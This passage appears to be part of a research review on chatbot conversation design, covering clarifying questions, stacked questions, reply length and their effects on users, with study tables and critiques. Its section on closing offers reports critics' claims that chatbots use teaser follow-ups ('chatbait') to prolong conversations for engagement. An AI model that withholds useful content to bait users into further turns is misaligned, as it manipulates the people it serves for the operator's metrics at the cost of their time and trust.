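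These results show that preference training can make a model worse at choosing when to ask, but they don't isolate the effect of judging one message at a time. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) came closer to doing so in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*. They used short factual questions, many of them ambiguous, such as one about "football" that could mean either of two sports. For each question, a model proposed six clarifying questions. The researchers ranked these in different ways and trained the model on each ranking.

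One ranking came from an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. Another came from simulating several users, each with a different meaning in mind, who answered the clarifying question. This ranking depended on how many of them then got the answer they expected. The table gives the resulting F1 scores, from 0 to 100, which combine the share of expected answers a system found with the share of its answers that were right.

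| Starting model | Before preference training | Ranked by single-message reward model | Ranked by what happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Ranking by looking a turn ahead added 4 to 6 points over the ordinary reward model in every case. But this ranking also used the correct answers, which the reward model didn't have, so some of its advantage may come from those answers rather than from looking ahead.

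All the systems in that table asked a question every time, so the table compares only which question they asked. Zhang, Knox and Choi also trained models that could either ask or answer. Training on preferences based on the next turn raised the share of requests that received a question from 12% to 56% for Llama 2, from 40% to 57% for Llama 3 and from 43% to 61% for Gemma, even though ties went to the direct answer. This is the best evidence that the way developers judge replies affects how often a model asks. But the extra questions were poorly targeted. Llama 2's choice to ask or answer matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, against 52.1% for random choices with the same share of questions. The study also didn't train a version of these models on single-message preferences, which would have made the test more direct.

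### Checklists, forms and earlier turns

A checklist in the system prompt could be enough to make a chatbot ask several questions at once, even if its training didn't encourage this. In the psychiatric study, the one prompted chatbot without a list of subjects asked the fewest questions per turn, although the comparison was small.

Koyuturk and colleagues' transcripts fit this pattern. One of their prompts had numbered rules, including one to ask about age and level of knowledge and another to ask about culture. In one run, ChatGPT asked for all three in its first message, despite another rule to wait for answers. In a second run, it asked for age and education first and left culture for the next turn. Another prompt listed steps in sequence, which were to explain one point, ask one short question, wait for the answer, give feedback, then continue. With that prompt, ChatGPT mostly asked one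 question per turn. The two prompts differed in many other ways, so this is anecdotal evidence that the form of a list matters as well as its presence.

A checklist can't be the only reason models ask several questions at once. The prompt for the logged run with 1.6 questions per turn named no topics to ask about. As Herlihy and colleagues describe it, their instruction to ask about missing details didn't name any either, although GPT-4 could have made its own list of what was missing. *ReqElicitGym* (2026) is a benchmark that tests models as interviewers on software requirements. Its prompt allows only one question per turn or a signal to finish. Its designers included the limit to prevent several questions at once, so they evidently expected models to ask them without it.

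Training text may also lead models to ask several questions at once, because it presumably contains many forms and questionnaires. A clinic's intake form lists name, age, medication and allergies together, and a model told to act as a clinic's interviewer might ask for them together too. This explanation is plausible for lists of short, unrelated questions, but it fits the logged teaching conversation less well. There, ChatGPT typically asked whether something had happened and then how it had affected the user, which is closer to how people talk. None of these studies tested the explanation. Researchers could do so by training two small models on the same text, with the forms removed for one, and giving both the same interviewing job.

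OpenAI's guidance may be a more direct influence. If the fine-tuning examples resemble the guidance's reply about a Valentine's card, which asks several questions at once, the model learns to do the same by imitation, even if raters' preferences play no part. OpenAI doesn't publish those examples, so this too is an inference.

Models also tend to continue patterns in the conversation so far. A chatbot that asks two questions in its first turn has an example to copy in the second, which may be why the logged lesson had two in each of its first four turns. But copying can't explain why a first turn has several questions, such as the opening message that asked for age, education and culture. Shaikh and colleagues' experiment also suggests that copying has limits. For each reply, GPT-3.5 was given earlier messages written by real supporters, who asked follow-ups in 28% of their messages, but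 it asked them in only 11% of its own. A direct test would be to rewrite the first turn of a logged interview to have either one question or three, and compare what the model writes next.

### Closing offers

Closing offers don't fit the single-exchange explanation well. The model has already answered, and a rater who scores that reply alone won't see the turn the offer invites. Raters might still like an offer because it seems helpful. However, Shaikh and colleagues counted questions of any kind in UltraFeedback and found that replies with questions were less common among the preferred ones.

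Critics argue that the offers serve the companies by keeping people in the conversation. Newser's *Chatbots Are Trapping Us With Endless Engagement Prompts* (2025) summarises an experiment by Lila Shroff of The Atlantic, in which ChatGPT kept offering her headache remedies, each supposedly quicker than the last. MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* argues that OpenAI, which isn't yet profitable, could make ChatGPT more attractive to advertisers if people came back more often. ChatGPT reportedly has 800 million weekly users, but 80% of users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. This gives OpenAI an incentive to prolong conversations, but doesn't show that the company acted on it.

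The wording of some offers is better evidence for the charge. MediaCat quotes an offer to reveal "the one life changing hack you might have missed". If the hack is useful and short, a helpful reply would include it. Asking "Would you like a table?" is different because a table takes up space and many users won't want one.

Some users think the follow-up offers are meant to help. *Continuation prompt strategy*, a user's post on OpenAI's forum, describes them as a way to anticipate the next request and save people typing. Another user's post there, *Feedback on Forced Follow-Up Prompts in ChatGPT*, suggests they are meant both to encourage engagement and to help less experienced people who don't know how to respond, though that user still finds them artificial. Both users are guessing at OpenAI's reasons.

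The habit isn't confined to OpenAI. In *Model keeps asking “Is there anything else I can help you with?”*, Hernando complained on Google's developer forum that a model ended almost every reply with that question, and someone replied that they had passed the complaint to an internal team. The phrase is a standard courtesy in customer service, so a model could easily learn it from examples of polite assistants, even if nobody wanted to prolong the conversation.

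In its guidance on goodbyes and its March 2026 update against teasing phrases, OpenAI treats some closing offers as faults, but neither document explains where the teasers came from. OpenAI may have corrected an unintended result of training or dropped something it had encouraged. A reward for longer conversations or more frequent visits could produce closing offers even if nobody had asked for them. The most useful evidence would therefore be a record of what OpenAI rewarded in training and which results it used to choose between versions.

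## What long replies do to readers and to the rest of the conversation

Long replies take more time to read, and in one experiment longer and denser messages made people more inclined to stop using a chatbot. It is less clear that long replies make answers harder to understand, because readers sometimes need the extra explanation. A long reply also becomes part of the input for every later reply. Simulated conversations from 2025 tended to end in worse answers when the replies were longer. The effect was modest, and newer commercial models seem to lose less accuracy when a user spreads a request over several messages.

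### The time it takes to read

At an assumed reading speed of 240 words a minute, a patient would need about 16 seconds for the physicians' average answer in *ThReadMed-QA* (62 words) and 97 seconds for GPT-5's (386 words). The other four models' answers averaged between 227 and 330 words, which would take 57 to 83 seconds to read.

Reading time grows with each question. Three-quarters of the conversations in the benchmark had exactly three questions. At these average lengths, a patient would read three answers from a physician in about 47 seconds and three from GPT-5 in nearly five minutes. Many people would skim the longer answers and risk missing something.

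Not all of the 324 extra words are excess. The physicians were writing on a Reddit forum, presumably in their spare time, so their brevity may reflect how busy they were more than what patients needed. The benchmark also includes only conversations in which the patient asked at least two more questions, so it leaves out every case where the first short answer was enough. Even so, three average physician answers total 186 words, less than half the length of one average GPT-5 reply.

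Within each model, longer answers scored about the same as shorter ones. The rank correlation between length and score was between −0.02 and 0.02 for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It was −0.09 for GPT-4o, whose longer answers scored very slightly lower. These correlations mix easy questions with hard ones, which may need longer answers and still score worse, so they can't show how cutting a particular answer in half would change its score.

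### What users do after a long reply

Two studies from 2026 looked for signs of difficulty in real conversations, with opposite results. In the 84,000 conversations about money and health that Wang and colleagues analysed, longer replies were associated with fewer repeated requests. For each extra word in the average reply, the odds of a repeat were 0.997 times as high, which compounds to about 26% lower odds over 100 words (0.997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74).

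The relation between reply length and repeated requests also depended on how varied the reply's vocabulary was. Wang and colleagues measured variety by how long a passage goes on before its words become repetitive. Among short replies, a more varied vocabulary was associated with fewer repeated requests. This advantage shrank as replies got longer, and in the money conversations it disappeared at about 600 words. They found the same kind of interaction between length and vocabulary in the health conversations, which makes it less likely to be due to chance.

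Requests for clarification followed a different pattern. In the money conversations, they depended on the combination of length and density, the ratio of nouns, verbs and adjectives to other words. As replies got longer, users were less likely to say they hadn't understood if density was low, but more likely to if it was high. The lines for low and high density crossed at around 150 to 200 words, but Wang and colleagues warn against treating either crossing point as a general limit. The health conversations showed no clear interaction between length and density.

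These measures can make a long reply look better than it was. Someone who gives up after one exhausting reply never repeats a request or asks for clarification, so the conversation counts as free of difficulty. The statistical models adjusted for the subject, the user's purpose, the chatbot and several features of the writing, but not for the number of messages. If long replies drive some people away, part of the apparent benefit of long replies could come from users who left.

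The second study, *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues, 2026), is about students who were already confused. The data came from logs of an undergraduate course on artificial intelligence, where students could ask a tutor built on GPT-4o mini for help with assignments. The researchers used a language model to find messages in which a student repeated a question or showed the same error after the tutor had replied. They then compared the length of the tutor's next reply with what the student wrote afterwards.

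Across 1,718 such cases from 152 students, each extra 100 words in the tutor's reply went with 20% lower odds of observed understanding and 10% higher odds of renewed confusion. Students showed understanding in 12% of cases overall, so 20% lower odds would take that to just under 10%. They showed understanding after 16% of the shortest quarter of replies and 6% of the longest quarter, while renewed confusion rose from 21% to 30%.

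The first outcome, "understanding", is defined loosely. It includes students who said something like "got it", but also students who moved to a new topic without mentioning any confusion, some of whom may have given up. In more than 60% of cases, the student showed neither understanding nor renewed confusion. Sharmin and colleagues also had to exclude 194 confused messages, about a tenth of the total, because the student wrote nothing after the tutor's reply. Some of those students may have run out of patience, so this study too is missing the people who matter most to an operator worried about abandonment.

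The two results may be compatible. The tutor's replies averaged 442 words, and every student in the analysis had already failed to follow at least one of them. Adding 100 words to one of those replies is different from adding them to a brief answer about a tax credit.

Neither study shows that length caused what followed. A difficult question can both lead a model to write more and confuse the reader, so length and confusion could rise together even if the extra words did no harm. Sharmin and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Wang and colleagues adjusted for what the user was trying to do, but a broad label such as "complex research" covers both easy and hard questions. After all their adjustments, the odds of repeating a request were still about four times as high for Gemini users as for ChatGPT users. This unexplained difference may reflect the users as much as the models, because people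 chose their own chatbot.

### Experiments on readers

An experiment can avoid the problem of difficult questions by giving different people longer and shorter versions of the same text. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Cues, Cognitive Load, and Social Fatigue*, came closest to this for customer service. They showed each of four groups dialogues that were either long or short and either high or low in information. Both greater length and more information raised people's stated intention to stop using the system.

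The researchers measured length in words and information by the variety of nouns, using Shannon's formula for entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If pᵢ is noun i's share of all the nouns, five different nouns used once each give about 2.3 bits, while one noun used five times gives zero. This measures variety rather than usefulness, so a reply naming five irrelevant products would score as high as one naming the five documents a customer needs for a return. The result for information therefore doesn't mean that customers dislike getting the facts they asked for.

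Wu and colleagues attribute the whole effect to two intermediate steps. Longer and denser dialogues increased cognitive load (the mental effort of processing them), which increased social fatigue (exhaustion from interacting), which increased the intention to stop using the chatbot. That order is plausible, but ratings of all three can't establish it, because people who feel tired of a chatbot may also report that it took more effort. A stated intention to stop is also weaker evidence than actually stopping. In their follow-up study of customers' own accounts, readability was one of several obstacles, along with technical failures and awkward interaction.

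Length may also affect whether readers notice a mistake. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 24 people GPT-5's answers to 15 reasoning questions and asked whether each answer was correct. Eight answers were correct, and in the other seven the researchers had changed the conclusion but not the reasoning before it, so a careful reader could see that the two didn't match. The table gives the estimated share of correct judgements, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

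| | Short explanation | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answer was wrong | 25% (13–42) | 54% (36–71) | 31% (17–49) |
| GPT-5's answer was right | 72% (53–85) | 81% (72–88) | 80% (54–93) |

With a short explanation, people accepted a wrong answer three times out of four. Medium-length explanations worked best, but people still accepted wrong answers about half the time. A very short explanation may give readers too little to check, and a longer one may make a contradiction harder to notice.

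The evidence for a best length is weak, however. The intervals overlap, and Friedman and colleagues sorted the 15 answers into three groups by length afterwards instead of writing three versions of each explanation, so the groups contain different questions. Seven answers were wrong, an average of two or three per group, so one obvious error among the medium-length answers could produce much of the difference. Wang and colleagues overstate the study's design when they cite it as having varied length experimentally. Even the longest explanation had only 150 words, well under half the length of GPT-5's average reply to a patient.

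The missing experiment would randomly assign users to read either an adequate reply or the same reply with only the excess removed, then measure what they understood and whether they stayed. Wu and colleagues varied length separately from information, but they measured intentions. Friedman and colleagues measured judgement, but the question varied along with the length.

### How a long reply affects the ones after it

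A model's input includes its own earlier replies, so any guess it made in the first turn is still there in the fifth. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) examines what happens when a user reveals a request gradually, as people often do.

The researchers took 600 complete instructions from existing tests and divided each into small pieces, which they call shards. One instruction was a school mathematics problem about a boy who makes 20 snowballs an hour while two melt every 15 minutes, and who wants 60. The first shard only asks how long it will be before he is ready for the snowball fight. The others supply the rate, the target and the melting. A model that answers once it has the rate and the target will give three hours. When the shard about melting arrives, the model has to discard that answer and recalculate with a net gain of 12 snowballs an hour, which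 gives five hours.

Laban and Hayashi ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries. A simulated user, played by GPT-4o-mini, revealed at most one shard (a piece of the task's instructions) per turn. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the shards ran out.

Models scored 39% lower on average when they received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. When the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list, models kept about 95% of their original score, so rewording doesn't explain the drop. Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The models' best attempts at an instruction were only somewhat worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled.

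To test the effect of length, Laban and Hayashi ranked each model's ten conversations about the same instruction by the average length of the model's replies, then split them into five groups of two. Comparing conversations about the same instruction avoids a problem in the studies of real users, where some questions are harder than others. The scores in the table run from 0 to 100.

| Task | Shortest replies | Second fifth | Middle fifth | Fourth fifth | Longest replies |
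|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 55.3 | 52.3 | 48.9 | 46.9 | 42.5 |
| Mathematics | 62.9 | 64.0 | 62.1 | 60.9 | 56.1 |
| Database queries | 43.8 | 40.0 | 37.3 | 34.3 | 31.3 |
| Commands to other software | 41.5 | 49.6 | 54.2 | 53.6 | 50.8 |
| Captions for tables | 25.0 | 24.3 | 24.0 | 23.1 | 21.8 |
| Summaries | 15.4 | 14.7 | 13.5 | 12.0 | 10.3 |
| Mean of the six tasks | 40.7 | 40.8 | 40.1 | 38.6 | 35.6 |

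Scores were lower with the longest replies than with the shortest on every task except writing commands to other software, where scores were lowest with the shortest replies. On average, nearly all of the decline occurred in the two groups with the longest replies.

Laban and Hayashi suggest that longer replies contain more assumptions, which the model later confuses with what the user said. Their other results fit this. In the programming and mathematics conversations, the average score was 30.9 when the model first gave a complete answer in the opening fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth. Models also tended to build on their earlier attempts without removing what no longer applied. Even the programs that worked were 27% longer than those written from the complete instruction.

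But failure may also cause length. A successful conversation stops at the first correct answer, while a failing one continues, and on most of the tasks where the researchers measured it, later attempts were longer than early ones. Failing conversations therefore collect more of the long replies. This could account for some of the decline in programming and database queries. It is a poorer explanation for summaries, which the researchers scored on a scale and not as right or wrong, and there the score still fell by a third. (The captions are weaker evidence, since their score depends on matching the wording of a reference caption and tends to penalise extra words.)

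Length also can't be the main reason for the 39% drop. On programming, the 15 models averaged about 72 with the complete instruction and about 51 when it arrived in shards. The sharded conversations with the shortest replies averaged 55. Even if brevity caused the difference of about 4 points, it would recover only about a fifth of the loss.

When Laban and Hayashi added a final message repeating everything the user had said, GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, about halfway to the 93.0 it achieved with the complete instruction. Some of the gain came from the extra attempt this message gave the model. Still, the improvement suggests that models have trouble combining facts scattered through a conversation, and long replies put more text between those facts.

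### Newer models, and replies that shrink

All of those models date from 2025 or earlier. In September 2026, Teja, Khan and colleagues ran a similar test with questions about pictures, reported in *Composition, Not Conversation*. In one version, the model could see the whole picture but received the question in pieces. Average accuracy fell from 60% to 46% across 11 open models, but only from 69% to 65% for GPT-5.6-Luna and from 86% to 84% for Gemini-3.7-Flash.

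Short questions about pictures are different from programming tasks, so this result doesn't prove that newer models have overcome the problem. It is still a reason not to apply the 39% figure to a current commercial chatbot without testing that chatbot.

Replies can also get shorter as a conversation goes on. In Teja and colleagues' test, the first attempt at an answer averaged 86 characters and the tenth averaged 57, while models given the complete question at once used 18. The answers were therefore padded from the first attempt, as soon as information was missing. Part of the later decline may arise because only some conversations reached a tenth attempt. The tasks may also explain why Laban and Hayashi's result was different. A model can keep adding lines to a program, but the answer to a question about a picture is often a word or two.

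Longer replies were still less accurate when the information came over several turns. Averaged across the open models, accuracy fell steadily from 49% for the shortest fifth of a model's replies to 41% for the longest. When everything came in one turn, accuracy rose from 56% for the shortest fifth to 59% for the middle fifth, then dropped to 41% for the longest. Teja and colleagues think that a model with the whole scene available can use some extra words to reason about it, for example by describing objects and checking how they relate, but that without the whole scene the extra words are mostly hedging.

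That explanation makes sense, but the comparison is less careful than Laban and Hayashi's. Teja and colleagues sorted each model's replies by length across all the questions, so the longest group may contain the hardest questions. Gemini-3.7-Flash also departed from the average. With everything in one turn, it did best in the second-longest group, at 90% against 82% for the shortest.

*ThReadMed-QA* tests more directly whether long earlier replies do harm, and the result goes against the idea. The researchers replaced each model's earlier answers with the physicians' answers, which were about a quarter to a sixth as long, and then had the model answer the patient's next question. If the model's own long replies had been lowering its score, the score should have risen. On the third question, scores instead fell from 59.0 to 50.0 for GPT-5, from 50.2 to 45.4 for GPT-4o and from 40.1 to 35.7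 for Llama 3.3. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 47.3 to 50.8, and the change in Gemini's was small enough to be chance.

The replacement changed content and style as well as length, so it doesn't isolate the effect of brevity. A model's own long answer may contain a useful analysis of the patient's symptoms that a physician wouldn't write down. The models may also have copied the physicians' short style and left out warnings that the scoring required.

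*ThReadMed-QA* nevertheless suggests that GPT-4o's less wordy style helped limit its loss to 8 points between the first question and the third. The paper's figures don't support this. Claude Haiku wrote the shortest replies of the five models and lost the most, 25 points, while Llama wrote more than GPT-4o and lost 7.

### When readers need more

How much detail readers need depends on what they are trying to do. In Wang and colleagues' data, the odds of a complaint that the reply was hard to understand were about 2.6 times as high when someone wanted to learn about finance as in otherwise similar conversations without that purpose. The odds were about 25% lower when someone was looking up a simple fact. Cutting every reply to two sentences would probably help people looking up facts but leave those learning about finance with too little explanation.

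What a reply contains may matter more than its length. Among the confused students in Sharmin and colleagues' study, the odds of observed understanding were about twice as high when the tutor gave an analogy, a comparison or an example, after adjusting for length. Only 90 of the 1,718 replies did so, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the finding is a reasonable guide to what to keep when shortening a reply. A 40-word worked example is probably worth keeping more often than a fourth possible cause or a restatement of the question.

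Headings and lists aren't a reliable substitute for shortening a reply. In both subject areas that Wang and colleagues studied, more formatting was associated with slightly more repeated requests, although in health it was also associated with fewer complaints of misunderstanding. Formatting probably helps people find the part of a reply they need, but they still have to read that part.

People's preferences are an imperfect guide, partly because raters tend to favour length. Friedman and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people preferred more help from an AI because it took less effort, but scored better on a test after a moderate amount. That study concerned the amount of assistance, not the length of replies. Still, a reader can like a thorough answer and remember little of it, so operators of chatbots that explain things should test what users understood as well as ask whether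 they liked the reply.

A chatbot can serve both kinds of reader by giving the short answer first and explaining further when asked. Wang and colleagues propose comparing staged explanations with complete ones, but they haven't run that experiment. With staged explanations, people who only wanted the fact can stop after the short answer, but everyone else has to send another message, and someone who doesn't know what is missing may not think to ask for it. For that reason, a warning that a medicine is unsafe with alcohol belongs in the first reply, even if the patient only asked about the dose.

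## What several questions at once do to users, and how many to ask

When a chatbot puts two unrelated questions into one turn, some people answer only one of them, and the chatbot may never return to the other. Interviews with clinic patients support this. None of the user studies below varied only the number of questions per turn, so it is unknown whether asking several at once also drives people away. Asking about one subject per turn is still a sensible default for most interviews, but the case for it weakens when every extra turn makes the user wait a long time.

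### What surveys and everyday talk suggest

Survey researchers call a question double-barrelled when it asks about two things but allows only one answer, as in "Are you satisfied with your pay and your hours?" An employee who likes the pay but hates the hours has no truthful answer. If the employee ticks "no", the researcher can't tell what the complaint is about, and surveying more employees won't help. Textbooks on questionnaire design have warned against such questions for decades.

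Stacked questions are usually less harmful in a chat than in a survey, because the user can type an answer to each. The survey researchers' warning applies in full only when the user gives a single response, such as a number from 1 to 10, a button press or a bare "yes".

The sociologist Harvey Sacks, who helped found conversation analysis (the close study of recorded talk), argued in a 1973 lecture, published in 1987, that people prefer to place an answer directly after its question. He called this a preference for contiguity. When someone asks two questions in a row, only the second is next to the reply, so people tend to answer that one first and then go back. If a friend asks, "How's your mother? And are you coming on Sunday?", a natural reply is, "Yes, around noon. She's much better, thanks."

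People don't always go back to the earlier question, because they may forget it or the other speaker may respond first. The first of two questions should therefore be more likely to go unanswered, but chatbot transcripts only partly support this. One patient in the psychiatric study answered the second question and ignored the first, as Sacks would predict, but the students in Zhang and colleagues' interviews often answered only the first part. That is surprising because those interviews were spoken and should have resembled ordinary conversation more closely. Part of the explanation may be that at least one of the second questions mostly reworded the first. An operator who needs a particular answer would do better to ask that question alone, because putting it first or last doesn't reliably get an answer.

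### Patients at a walk-in clinic

Li, Gross and colleagues, in *Beyond the Waiting Room*, studied 33 patients at a clinic near Toronto in the summer of 2023. Before seeing a doctor, each patient had a typed conversation with what they believed was a chatbot. It was GPT-4 for 16 of them and a medical professional for the other 17. Both used the same script of 15 questions about symptoms, medication and medical history. In early trials GPT-4 tended to ask several questions at once, so the researchers instructed it to ask them "one question at a time".

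Despite the rule against it, both GPT-4 and the professionals occasionally asked two questions in one message. GPT-4 did so five times in 16 conversations and the professionals seven times in 17. (Two of the percentages printed beside these counts are ten times too small.) In five of those seven cases, the professionals asked what the patient's symptoms were and how long they had lasted, a habit from face-to-face consultations. GPT-4 twice asked whether the patient had anything to add about their symptoms and, in the same message, whether they had any chronic conditions.

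Patients told the researchers that when a message paired unrelated questions, the subject seemed to have changed, which discouraged them from answering the first. One couldn't think of anything to add at that moment and felt that the chatbot "moved on quickly". An open question takes time because the patient has to search their memory, so it gets neglected when a much easier yes-or-no question follows straight after. This is the most direct evidence from real users on asking several questions at once, but it comes from remarks in optional interviews about a handful of messages.

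GPT-4 also asked what survey researchers call double-barrelled questions. It asked one patient to rate the severity of three symptoms together, and the patient replied with a single number, so the doctor couldn't know which symptom the number described. The professionals tended to take complaints one at a time.

The professionals took complaints separately and generally asked more follow-up questions, which made their conversations longer. Each side sent nearly three more messages on average than in the GPT-4 conversations. Patients still rated the two kinds of conversation similarly, with no statistically significant differences. A few more turns on relevant matters evidently didn't bother them much. However, these patients had at least half an hour to wait and received 15 Canadian dollars for taking part. Many others at the clinic felt too ill to join the study, so the results may not apply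 to people who are unwell or in a hurry.

*A Comparative Analysis of Information Gathering by Chatbots, Questionnaires, and Humans* (Li, Tauseef and colleagues, 2025) examined the quality of the answers. Of its 45 patients, 16 talked to GPT-4, 16 talked to a professional, and 13 answered a fixed questionnaire, one question at a time. The GPT-4 group exactly matches the earlier study's in sex, age, education and technical skill, and the professionals' group matches apart from one missing man. The second study therefore very probably reanalyses the same conversations with 13 new patients added, so the two shouldn't count as independent evidence.

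Two researchers counted an answer as satisfactory only if it was clear, detailed, informative and relevant. Patients' first answers were satisfactory about 80% of the time with the questionnaire and 85% with either GPT-4 or a professional, a difference that could be due to chance.

One question in the script, which asked whether patients used "tobacco, alcohol, or recreational drugs", did much worse than that. First answers were satisfactory for 8 of 16 patients with GPT-4, 8 of 13 with the questionnaire and 12 of 16 with a professional. For a plain question about allergies, every answer to GPT-4 and the questionnaire was satisfactory. Li and colleagues suggest that asking about all three substances at once produced unclear answers. They also suggest that patients may not have wanted to discuss these substances, or may have thought them irrelevant to a sore ear.

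Other questions in the script weaken the first explanation, since combining questions evidently doesn't always spoil the answer. One item asked whether patients had had treatment before and, if so, what it was, and 94% of first answers to GPT-4 were satisfactory. For another item, which combined personal and family history of mental illness, 81% were satisfactory. Unlike the tobacco item, the treatment item makes it obvious that a bare "yes" isn't enough.

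The harm from an incomplete answer also depends on whether the interviewer follows up. After an unsatisfactory first answer, the professionals asked a follow-up question 22 of 41 times, and GPT-4 only 8 of 37. By the end, all of the professionals' patients had given a satisfactory answer about tobacco, alcohol and drugs, compared with 62.5% of GPT-4's. When GPT-4 did follow up, it almost always got the missing information. Newer models may follow up more reliably, but an operator should check this before letting a chatbot ask several questions at once, because one that doesn't follow up will leave gaps in the record.

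### Asking more before answering

The clinic's chatbot had a list to complete, but an assistant that asks clarifying questions could instead answer at once. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?*, built two GPT-4 chatbots on Slack, a workplace messaging service. One answered immediately, and the other first asked 3, 5 or 7 clarifying questions, depending on the participant's group.

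Each of the 24 participants asked each chatbot three assigned questions taken from Reddit. Some suited a conversation, such as whether any bad situation can become a good one, and others called for a direct answer, such as where to watch a particular TV series. The table shows average satisfaction on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Clarifying questions before the answer | None | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
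| Questions suited to conversation | 3.64 | 3.44 | 3.57 | 4.33 |
| Questions suited to a direct answer | 4.36 | 4.13 | 4.20 | 4.17 |

For requests that called for clarification, asking seven questions seems to have helped compared with answering immediately. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.041), but it rests on only 12 conversations with seven questions, and the researchers tested several differences. Asking three questions did no better than asking none. For requests that called for a direct answer, people were slightly less satisfied when the chatbot asked either three or seven questions, but those differences are small enough to be chance. One participant said they preferred the direct chatbot when they needed a quick answer, but would choose the one that asked questions for a complicated situation.

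In pilot sessions, asking ten or more questions per request made the study last over an hour and a half and tired people out. But each participant took three requests to the questioning chatbot, so ten questions per request would have meant thirty in a sitting, on problems that weren't their own. The fatigue therefore doesn't show that ten questions are too many for one conversation. The experiment also varied the number of questions and the number of turns together, so it can't show whether people would have liked seven questions in one message less than seven asked one at a time.

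Clarifying questions can also change what people do with the answer. In *Is That Clear*, 180 people worked through everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds, renting an apartment or arranging a group dinner. Half of them immediately got a recommendation of about 200 words. The other half first answered two clarifying questions, each with two options, and got a recommendation that followed their choices. Two out of every three recommendations contained a planted mistake that broke one of the requirements shown on screen.

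| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Average time reading the recommendation | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Two easy questions didn't exhaust people's patience. People rated the effort of answering them at 2.8 out of 7 and felt better understood afterwards. But they also checked the recommendations less and accepted more mistakes. They accepted 60% of flawed recommendations when the mistake concerned a subject the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it didn't. In one scenario, the user needed a smart lock installed within one week, and the assistant asked whether they would install it themselves. A user who said yes could then get a plan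 for installing a lock that took two weeks to arrive.

Some of the faster acceptance was reasonable, because the recommendations fitted people better. Requests for changes based on taste fell from 19% of cases to 11%. The experiment can't separate the effect of being asked questions from the effect of getting a more suitable answer. It also compared two questions with none, so it doesn't show how to divide questions between turns. It does show that satisfaction and quick acceptance are poor measures on their own, because an operator who relied on them would conclude that the questions had only helped.

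### Models of patience and cost

Researchers have also tried to work out mathematically when a question is worth asking. In Wang and Ai's simulations, each user has a limit on total questions, ρ (rho), and a separate limit on irrelevant ones, τ (tau). A user with τ = 0 leaves at the first irrelevant question, and a user with τ = 1 leaves at the second.

Users who tolerate even one irrelevant question are much more likely to stay to the end. Suppose one question in ten is irrelevant and the chatbot asks eight. A user with τ = 0 stays only if all eight are relevant, and the probability of that is 0.9⁸, or 43%. A user with τ = 1 also stays if exactly one is irrelevant, which raises the probability to 0.9⁸ + 8 × 0.1 × 0.9⁷, or 81%.

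Wang and Ai tested several strategies on technical-support conversations from a Microsoft forum, using software that picked each question or answer from a set of candidates. The table shows how often simulated users with no limit on the total number of questions got the right answer.

| Strategy | Leaves at first bad question (τ = 0) | Forgives one (τ = 1) | Forgives two (τ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
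| Answer at once | 39.9% | 39.9% | 39.9% |
| Always ask one question first | 37.9% | 43.7% | 46.0% |
| Always ask two questions first | 7.2% | 8.9% | 10.3% |
| Decide each time whether to ask | 44.6% | 46.5% | 47.9% |

Always asking one question first helped only if users would tolerate a bad one. Always asking two did terribly, largely because of the data. The original conversations averaged 1.7 clarifying questions, so many had no relevant second question. The system had to ask one anyway, and the simulation treated questions from other conversations as bad. The last strategy avoided this by comparing the best available question with the best available answer before each turn, and it did best at every level of tolerance.

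This model doesn't show how the number of questions per turn affects patience, because ρ counts questions regardless of how the chatbot groups them into messages. In the model, eight questions use up the same amount of patience whether the chatbot asks them in one message or across eight.

Azzopardi, Aliannejadi and Kanoulas (2022), in *Towards Building Economic Models of Conversational Search*, replaced fixed limits with costs. In their model of a system that asks before it shows results, the user's total cost is

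cost = Q × (C_q + F × C_f + A × C_a)

Here Q is the number of queries the user writes, F is the number of rounds of clarifying questions per query, and A is the number of results the user checks per query. C_q, C_f and C_a are the costs of one query, one round of questions and one check.

Suppose, using invented figures, that writing a query takes 20 seconds, answering a question takes 10 and checking a result takes 15. A user who gets no questions and checks eight results spends 20 + 120 = 140 seconds. If two questions improve the search so much that the user only needs to check four results, the total is 20 + 20 + 60 = 100 seconds. If the questions don't help, the user still checks eight results, and the total is 20 + 20 + 120 = 160 seconds.

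Azzopardi and colleagues draw similar conclusions from their equations. A system should ask more when queries are hard to write or results are slow to check, and less when its questions are hard to answer. It should also ask fewer questions when they are better, because a good question leaves less for the next one to resolve.

But their formula for the benefit of a search can't reproduce the saving in my illustration. The benefit is Q^(α + γF) × A^β, where α, γ and β measure how much querying, answering questions and checking results contribute. If the user writes only one query, Q is 1, and 1 raised to any power is 1, so clarifying questions add nothing, however good they are. The formula suits a long search with many queries better than a chatbot helping with a single request. (Their second model, in which the questions come after the first results, doesn't have this problem.) They also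 didn't estimate any of the model's costs from real users, so it can help show whether to ask more or fewer questions, but not how many.

### One question per turn or several

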